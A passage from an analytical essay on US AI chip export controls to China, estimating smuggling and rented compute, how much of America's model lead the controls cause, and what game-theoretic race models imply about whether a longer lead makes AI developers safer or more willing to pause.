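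This shows that servers are shipped indirectly, which is not in itself illegal. The same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. The figures for Malaysia and Indonesia work out to $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

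The inference is reasonable but accounts for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. We cannot tell from an average price whether servers were smuggled or were expensive models exported under licence. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers. If each draws 14 kilowatts, as a typical eight-chip Blackwell server does, together they need about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The estimate could still be right, because $11 billion covers only one year and the authors believe that the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States.

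Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses different evidence but reaches a broadly similar result. It adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted to China, and separately estimates sales from reports on China's grey market. It concludes that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute.

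The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power in its list of diversion cases. An earlier estimate from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 alone, also with a very wide range.

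If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, R would be 1.5 times as large without them. With d = 7, that would add 7 × log2(1.5), or about four months, to the longest lead the compute advantage could give. Stopping smuggling now would not add those four months immediately, because the smuggled chips are already in China.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November 2026 rule, reports that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China owns but no idea how many it rents, because cloud companies don't publish the figure. If Chinese companies rented 5 per cent of the world's AI compute from American owners, the US share would fall from 72 to 67 per cent and China's would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. R would fall from seven to four and a half, and the longest lead it could give the US would fall from 20 months to 15.

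### How much of the lead comes from the controls

American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls, because they spend more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

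The AI Futures Project estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without the controls, and that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these estimates imply a compute ratio of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, close to Epoch AI's ratio of seven. Measured in doublings, the difference in spending accounts for 2.0 and the higher price for 0.7. By this rough division, the controls would be responsible for about a quarter of the compute lead and, if the model lead divides in the same way, for about two months out of seven.

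This probably understates the controls' effect, because they also affect spending. Companies don't budget for Blackwell chips they cannot legally buy. David Feith of the Hudson Institute testified in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to compute. If Chinese companies would have spent twice as much without the controls, the controls would account for 1.7 of the 2.7 doublings, or about four months of the model lead.

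China's own import restrictions are an argument for the lower figure. After Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, according to Epoch AI, so Beijing can keep Chinese purchases down even when Washington allows them. An estimate of two to four months fits the evidence, but it rests on a tentative price difference and a guess about spending.

Other analysts have estimated the effects of relaxing the controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that Chinese developers with H200s could build training clusters as powerful as American ones at 50 per cent extra cost. With the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the extra cost would be about 20 per cent. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that the sale of three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028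 or 2029.

Calculations like these show what the chips would make possible, but not how many of them Chinese companies would buy. Three million H200s at $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, well above Alibaba's entire three-year AI budget, so Chinese companies might not order that many even if Beijing allowed it.

### What the November 2026 rule may change

The licence requirement for renting out large amounts of compute began to affect the market almost at once. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans.

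*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) describes a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia's chips, together with efforts to stop distillation, could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from the chip restrictions and how much from the efforts to stop distillation.

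The rule leaves Chinese companies with the chips they already own, so it works by slowing the growth of their compute. If the compute available to Chinese developers doubled in 2027 instead of growing 3.3-fold along with America's, R would rise from seven to about 11.5, which would add at most five months to America's lead. Much of that gain would appear late in the year or in 2028, because developers train their models for months before releasing them. Huawei can't quickly make up the difference, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

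Some analysts expect a smaller lead. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper for which Tao writes, that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running finished models. In the same article, Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, accepted that the gap between the best models could last for quite some time, but thought China could still match or beat the United States at making AI cheap enough for wide use. Xiang's claim is about affordability, so it is compatible with a longer American lead in the best models.

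CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a stronger reason to expect the controls to have little effect on the models themselves. China needs only enough chips for one competitive training run, not as many as the United States has. The paper argues that China already has enough to match runs on about 100,000 chips and may keep up as American developers move to 300,000 or 500,000. But it also projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. By then, a shortage would limit the size of China's largest training run, as well as how many experiments its developers could run and how many customers they could serve.

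## Work out what a larger lead does to safety in a one-shot race

If the controls account for two to four months of America's seven-month lead, those months reduce the danger only if American developers use them to be more careful. In the simplest models, each competitor chooses once how careful to be, knowing that more care slows it down. In the best-known of these models, a larger lead makes the winner safer unless denying the follower chips increases its hostility by a larger proportion than it increases the lead.

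### The rules of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and chips, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

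The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a team that leads by 0.3 in capability can choose a safety level 0.3 higher than its rival's and still tie.

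### Why the leader stops at Δ/e

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, and the follower has two options:

- Accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
- Undercut the leader. To win, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ.

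The follower undercuts if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader would rather win at Δ/e than be overtaken, so it raises its safety to that level and no further. Safety cannot exceed 1, so s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for when every team knows every other team's capability. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write out the payoffs in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and also get the same formula.

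Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. With chip controls, the follower is China, so the relevant enmity is how much Beijing would mind an American victory. Washington's fear of a Chinese victory matters only if it changes Beijing's view.

The formula is also a best case. A follower that will lose anyway gains nothing by choosing a high safety level. If it chooses zero, the leader cannot go above Δ without losing. With Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's safety could therefore settle anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives some reason to expect the upper end. Its model adds luck to the race, which leaves a single solution, and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e as the luck shrinks to nothing.

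### Put chip denial into the formula

Denial is meant to raise Δ, but it may also raise e. This table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine.

| Case | Δ | e | Leader's safety | Follower's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Denial widens the margin only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Denial also raises enmity a lot | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
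| Break-even | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Denial makes the winner safer only if the margin grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. In the third row, the margin grows by a third but enmity grows by half, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 56 per cent. The rule stops applying once Δ reaches e, because the leader is then already completely safe.

Nobody knows how many months complete safety would add to development, so nobody can convert a seven-month lead into a value of Δ. But the rule depends only on proportional changes. If the margin is proportional to the lead, and the controls lengthened the lead from five months to seven, they raised the margin by 40 per cent. They then made the winner safer unless they raised Beijing's enmity by more than 40 per cent. If they lengthened the lead from three months to seven, enmity would have to more than double to cancel the gain.

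Enmity also cannot exceed 1 in this model. If Beijing already thought an American victory 75 per cent as bad as a disaster, its enmity would be 0.75 and could not rise by 40 per cent. Denial is therefore less risky against a rival that is already very hostile than against one that is fairly relaxed. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to the rival's victory. Allowing it would not change this result, because the follower cannot reduce its safety below zero.

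A leader could also try to lower the enmity e. Bova and colleagues study a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less painful. Suppose the winner gives away half and the loser thinks those gifts 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Their formula then reduces an enmity of 0.6 to an effective 0.375, and a margin of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5, a bigger gain than from raising Δ to 0.4. But the loser has to believe the promise, and Bova and colleagues accept that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

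### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| What teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
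| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how far ahead or behind it is can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a dangerous winner is likely only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks when the race is close. But teams take fewer risks when they can see that they are far apart, so public information can be safer than private information, as in the right-hand column.

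Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether public information is more dangerous than private information also depends on how much luck there is in the race. They call a race decisive if a small lead in score nearly guarantees victory, and they measure decisiveness with a number m. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and more than 99 per cent of the time at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6.

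Their historical example of a misjudged gap is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

Export controls can calm a follower by leaving it hopelessly behind, but only if it knows it is that far behind. American developers keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so Beijing has to estimate part of the gap. Revealing the gap should make Beijing less inclined to take risks if the gap is large, but could make it more inclined to if the gap is small.

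### When a follower gambles

In the Armstrong model the team with the highest score always wins, so a follower that is far behind has no reason to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower with weaker technology still has a chance of winning, and a larger lead can then increase the danger.

The model has two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one numerical case, the most powerful version carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster and the weaker one 1 per cent. A state that has fallen behind has only the risky option if it wants to compete now. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, at a much lower risk.

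Whether the follower deploys too early depends on its enmity multiplied by how well its less advanced technology works. If the product of the two is low, the follower waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. If it is high, the follower deploys too early, and the leader may also take more risk to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls when the follower catches up.

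So the most dangerous follower is one that is hostile, behind and still able to win. Partial chip controls could make China such a follower, while complete controls might leave it too far behind to try. Chinese models trail by seven months, which seems closer to the first case, although the paper doesn't provide a way to convert months into its measure of performance. Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from their results and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than changing the gap.

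*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points in the same direction, reporting that a player's position in the race affected how safely it developed AI. This is weak evidence about governments, because in the experiment only the player who took a risk could suffer from it, and the finding came from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered.

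*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how safety research can lead states to deploy dangerous technology sooner. At an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, they can settle on holding that version back until they have mastered the technology. Research that cuts the risk from 21 per cent to 16 could therefore raise the total danger. A state that uses its lead for safety research might gain less safety than the research alone would suggest.

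### What dearer compute does to safety spending

Denial also makes compute more expensive for Chinese developers, by about 60 per cent according to the AI Futures Project's estimate. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* whether a developer facing higher prices cuts its spending on safety or on performance.

Their developers buy compute and divide it between the two:

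- Performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- Safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

Safety here means the chance that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves its results. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by k, its safety changes by a factor of k^(α − θβ). For example, if α = β = 0.5 and the developer has four times as much compute, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 1.4 when θ = 0.5 and by 0.7 when θ = 1.5. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that, for identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ > α/β.

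Chip controls raise the price for only one side, so their effect on the gap between developers matters too. Jensen and colleagues find that a sufficiently large subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make the race less safe. If θ is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the weaker one, but at still higher values it is safest to help neither. If θ is low, widening the gap can lead the weaker developer to neglect safety when it otherwise would not have.

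Small and large controls may therefore have opposite effects, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The result for very large subsidies assumes that developers care about performance only because it helps them win. But companies that sell AI models earn money from better performance even when they have no close rival, so they may use part of a large advantage to improve performance further.

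Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, and did not prove that they hold in general. They note that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Without a good estimate of θ, the model cannot show whether more expensive compute makes Chinese developers more careful.

### If the choice is to race or pause

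In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice more like the one a government faces. A state can pause superintelligence development, which they treat as completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of losing control, C, exceed it.

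A state pauses if C is high enough, but the threshold differs between leader and follower. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and what capability it requires (W = 1 and σ = 0.1).

| Margin Δ | Leader pauses if the follower pauses | Follower pauses if the leader pauses | Leader pauses even if the follower races |
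|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C above 1.6 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C above 0.4 | C above 2.8 | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Any C | C above 3.6 | C above 1.4 |

A larger margin makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower more willing to race. The leader gains little from racing because it is already likely to win. The follower is likely to lose, but racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent at a margin of 0.2.

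Suppose both countries think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good (C = 2). If they are level, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. The risk of catastrophe is zero if both pause and 15 per cent if they don't. If one leads by a margin of 0.2, it pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The risk is then 15 per cent of 38 per cent, or about 6 per cent. By this calculation, denying China chips carries less risk than an uncontrolled race but prevents a mutual pause that might otherwise have been possible.

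Someone who thinks a mutual pause is unlikely should therefore prefer the larger margin. With C = 2, the risk at that margin is 6 per cent, which is lower than the average risk at parity unless a mutual pause is more than about 60 per cent likely. Making victory less valuable would help in either case. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold at a margin of 0.2 drops from 3.6 to 2.2.

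### Where the assumptions fail

The Δ/e rule assumes that making a system safer always slows development, which isn't true of every product. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, so their θ can be low or even negative for products like this. The same is probably partly true of work that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably, since customers want that too. Developers need a lead less for that work than for months of testing that customers never notice.

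The rule also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the follower still builds its own system, its safety level matters too. In the break-even row of the first table, denial leaves the leader's safety at 0.5 but cuts the follower's from 0.2 to 0.1. The margin would have to grow by more than the rule requires to make up for this. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which both states contribute to the risk and find that each then takes less care, because it gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

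The one-shot model also simplifies the race by putting a single prize at the end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, each with a small reward. If the final prize is close and much larger than those rewards, reckless competitors win out unless the risk of a setback is high. If the prize is far away, the steady rewards matter more and careful competitors do better. Chip controls could therefore do more harm if they convince Beijing that the prize is near than if Beijing sees them as an ordinary trade restriction.

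The most serious problem with applying these models to chip controls is that they treat each country as one competitor. In the Armstrong model, Δ is the gap between the first team and the second. If both are American companies that feel as much enmity toward each other as toward their Chinese rivals, denying chips to China leaves Δ unchanged.

Enmity probably differs between rivals, though. If it does, the leader's safety level can be no higher than the lowest value of Δ/e among its rivals. An American rival one month behind with an enmity of 0.1 would then limit the leader as much as a Chinese rival seven months behind with an enmity of 0.7. Denying China chips would help only if the Chinese rival had the lowest Δ/e.

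Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where an accident at any of them ruins all three. In his main scenario, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much compute each developer uses for research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the useful result is the comparison between the two cases. If only one developer slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears.

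This weakens the argument that American companies will slow down voluntarily if the controls give them a longer lead over China. It does less to weaken Amodei's political argument that a lead would make American regulation easier, because a law could impose the same rule on all the American companies at once. The relevant lead would then be America's lead over China, and the government would decide how to use it.

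The competitors in the Armstrong model also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms keep adjusting their speed and find that restraint can sometimes last.

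## Work out whether a leader slows down when rivals can respond

Developers can watch their rivals and change speed at any time. In models that allow for this, a longer lead doesn't always make the leader more careful and can make it less willing to stop. A longer lead over China also hardly affects an American company whose nearest rival is American.

### Two developers and a rising safety threshold

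In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the firm's distance above the threshold.

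A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In this model, pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold. A firm that races instead adds (1 − g)α to its yearly profit growth, and a rival that does the same takes back (1 − g)β. These quantities divide the outcomes into three regions, depending on the yearly rate of disaster when firms race:

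- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level on the threshold will not keep pacing. Even racing side by side pays better.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, which means that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

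This example uses invented numbers. Capability is measured in years of racing, with α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, and the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. Firms then always race if the rate is below 10 per cent a year, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above 20 per cent.

Under the pacing strategy, whichever firm is behind races. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, but then it pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they wait together for the threshold to catch up. If it is too far behind, they race forever, because a long wait would lose them profit while their existing models remained dangerous. With an invented disaster rate of 15 per cent and discount rate of 30 per cent a year, level firms wait only if safety can catch up within about a year.

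A larger lead makes the leader less willing to stop. Stopping pays off when the follower catches up and starts to hold back too, which takes longer if the lead is larger. In the same example, a leader on the threshold stops if its lead is less than about a year and a half of racing, and otherwise races forever. This is the opposite of the Δ/e rule, in which a larger margin lets the leader be safer.

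### A follower short of chips

Fudenberg and Koh model companies, and say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They assume both firms have the same top speed, whereas chip controls are meant to keep China's below that of the United States. The calculation below changes that assumption, so it is an application of their model and not one of their results.

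Let m be the follower's top speed. A leader that races ahead loses less profit to a slow follower than to a fast one, but it earns the same as before if the two pace side by side. With a constant disaster rate, the leader agrees to pace with a rival that is level with it only if that rate is at least (1 − g)α − (m − g)β. If m is no higher than g, the follower can never catch up with a leader that keeps to the threshold. The leader then gains nothing from the follower's restraint, so it keeps to the threshold only if the disaster rate is at least (1 − g)α.

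| Follower's top speed m | Disaster rate at which the leader will pace |
|---|---|
| 1 (no chip shortage) | 10% a year |
| 0.75 | 15% a year |
| 0.5 or less | 20% a year |

By this calculation, denying the follower chips makes the leader less likely to slow down. But the result depends on what the leader wants. In the model, a firm's profits grow at the same rate however far ahead it is, and being overtaken has no special effect. A government may instead mainly want to stay ahead of China. If China's top speed is below g, the United States can advance along the safety threshold indefinitely without losing its lead. Denial therefore gives a leader room to slow down if it fears being overtaken, which is the fear behind Amodei's argument, but not if it wants faster growth.

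Fear of being overtaken can also crowd out fear of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe harms every player equally. That harm cancels out when players compare their options, so each hurries to keep its rival from finishing first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the harm doesn't cancel out, because a leader that slows down makes the disaster less likely.

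The model makes two assumptions that matter for chip controls. The first is that only the more capable firm creates risk, so a Chinese developer that is behind is harmless however careless it is. The second is that the safety threshold rises at the same speed regardless of how much anyone spends on safety. A pause therefore makes the world safer even if the leader does no safety work during it, and the model cannot be used to test whether developers would use the time well.

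### Models that rivals cannot see

Pacing is harder to sustain when developers hide their strongest models. Fudenberg and Koh study this by adding a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly starts racing gets a head start equal to the delay. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lead it can keep.

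The higher the disaster rate, the longer the delay at which pacing still makes sense. In the invented example, pacing makes sense with a delay of up to about six months if the disaster rate is 11 per cent, and up to about three years if it is 15 per cent. Above 20 per cent, pacing makes sense whatever the delay, because racing is a bad idea even for a firm that nobody is watching.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their internal models. This would be much harder between the United States and China, because each would have to let the other learn about systems it considers important to its security.

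### A national lead is not a company's lead

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China to "buy more time to manage risks". An individual company may not be able to use that time. Suppose the best American developer is seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only one month ahead of another American developer. If the leader spends two months on extra safety tests, its American rival overtakes it, even though the United States is still six months ahead of China.

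Gan estimates how strongly this kind of competition discourages delay. He models three developers during what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and better models speed up research.

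Danger comes from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings also make later models safer. In the main scenario, a year of safety research using 5 per cent of compute cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent.

Arriving a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by 2.5. Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it:

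Required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In this example, there are three developers (N = 3) and the monthly discount rate (r) is 0.25 per cent. The effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (κ) is 0.075, and the prize is half of everything the developers stand to gain (π = 0.5). A leader would accept the delay only if it cut cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that binds all three developers, a cut of only 0.25 points would justify the delay, because the calculation includes the danger to everyone and nobody gains or loses ground on the others.

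This difference is why the common rule lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. Under the rule, developers use 0.06 per cent of their compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent without it. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 per cent, or about 4 per cent if the rule also directs a quarter of all compute to safety research. The rule's 51-month delay is longer than any plausible American lead over China. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the rule can cut the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent at best.

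If only one developer cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 per cent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57. This drop is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. Gan finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race because it doesn't limit speed.

Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but his prize formula gives a rough idea of what chip controls would change. With three American developers level with each other and a Chinese developer seven months behind, the Chinese developer wins the prize about 16 per cent of the time. If the controls account for two to four months of that gap, it would win 19 to 21 per cent of the time without them. With or without the controls, a month's head start improves an American developer's odds by an amount worth between 2.4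 and 2.5 per cent of its expected payoff. The controls barely change an American developer's reason to hurry, because most of what it could lose would go to the other American companies.

Publishing every research finding immediately would remove the race between American companies, since none could get ahead of the others. Gan finds that developers slow to the same pace under this ideal form of open source as under the common rule. But Chinese developers could read the findings too, which would work against the chip controls.

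#### Which inputs are assumed

The 18 months is an input to the model, so it is not evidence of how fast competition makes companies go. Gan takes it, and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that share. The 69 months is an output of the model, but it depends on these inputs and on his other assumptions, such as the size of the prize and how quickly safety research produces results.

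The gap between racing and a common rule narrows when the danger is lower. If the race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, and a racing developer needs only a 1.7-point reduction in risk, instead of 8.3, to accept a month's delay. If the race carries less than about a 12 per cent chance, impatience and counting only one's own share of the danger are enough to make developers go faster than the assumed speed, even without the prize.

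### More firms or more chips per firm

The number of competitors may matter as much as the gap between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of AGI to them is negative. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

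More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore give no general reason to expect a chip shortage to make developers more careful.

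Chip controls differ from this experiment because they take resources from only one side of the race. They could also change the number of firms, for example if a shortage left China with two frontier developers instead of six. That might make the Chinese part of the race safer, but it would not change the number of American competitors.

UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly, they should slow down too. In Gan's model the response is only partial, so a company that wants to lead by example needs to know how much its rivals will slow down.

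### If every American developer stops at once

If a law slowed all American developers equally, how long the slowdown could last would depend on how soon China caught up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates the catch-up time for a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, his term for learning from the leader.

Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as there is less left to learn. If the leader stops and the follower's own research speed stays constant, the follower catches up after

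T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan's main scenario adds growing compute and faster research from better models. A follower that starts six months behind then needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

He also tests several ways of holding the follower back:

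| Change to the follower | Time to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 14.9 months |

The second and third rows represent limits on hardware, and the last represents better security. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. Slowing the follower by 25 per cent therefore requires cutting its research compute by 44 per cent, which gives the leader a month and a half. Better protection against leaks and copying could give the leader more time, though he doesn't compare the two policies' costs or feasibility.

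The AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months is probably too generous to the United States. To match it, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese developer has nearly 30 per cent as much compute as its American counterpart. If the follower's research speed instead corresponds to about 18 per cent of the leader's compute, Gan finds that it catches up in 7.6 months, and at 50 per cent it takes six. A Chinese developer six months behind might therefore need only about seven months to catch up if American developers all stopped.

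Pausing also makes much less difference if China still builds the same systems. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29. But this assumes that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower carries on until it reaches the same level, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 per cent to 94. If Chinese developers also adopt half of the leader's progress in safety, the chance falls to 47 per cent. The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether the follower adopts the leader's safety gains.

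How American developers slow down also matters. If China keeps racing, a cap on monthly risk raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 97 per cent. The cap slows American developers mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period, with 5 per cent of compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, lowers the chance to 41 per cent. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger.

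### Does denial make a mutual pause easier?

A mutual pause can last longer than a pause by the US alone because neither country is catching up. But either could cheat, and a cheater gains ground faster as compute grows. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumes development at the start of the pause needs 12 months to overtake the leader. If it waits two years, it needs less than six months, although the visible gap hasn't changed. The other country then has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, so both must spend more on monitoring. With the costs and payoffs Gan chose for illustration, the agreement stops being worth that expense after about 19 months.

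Chip controls could make such an agreement easier to monitor, because limiting China's compute gives the United States more time to respond. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

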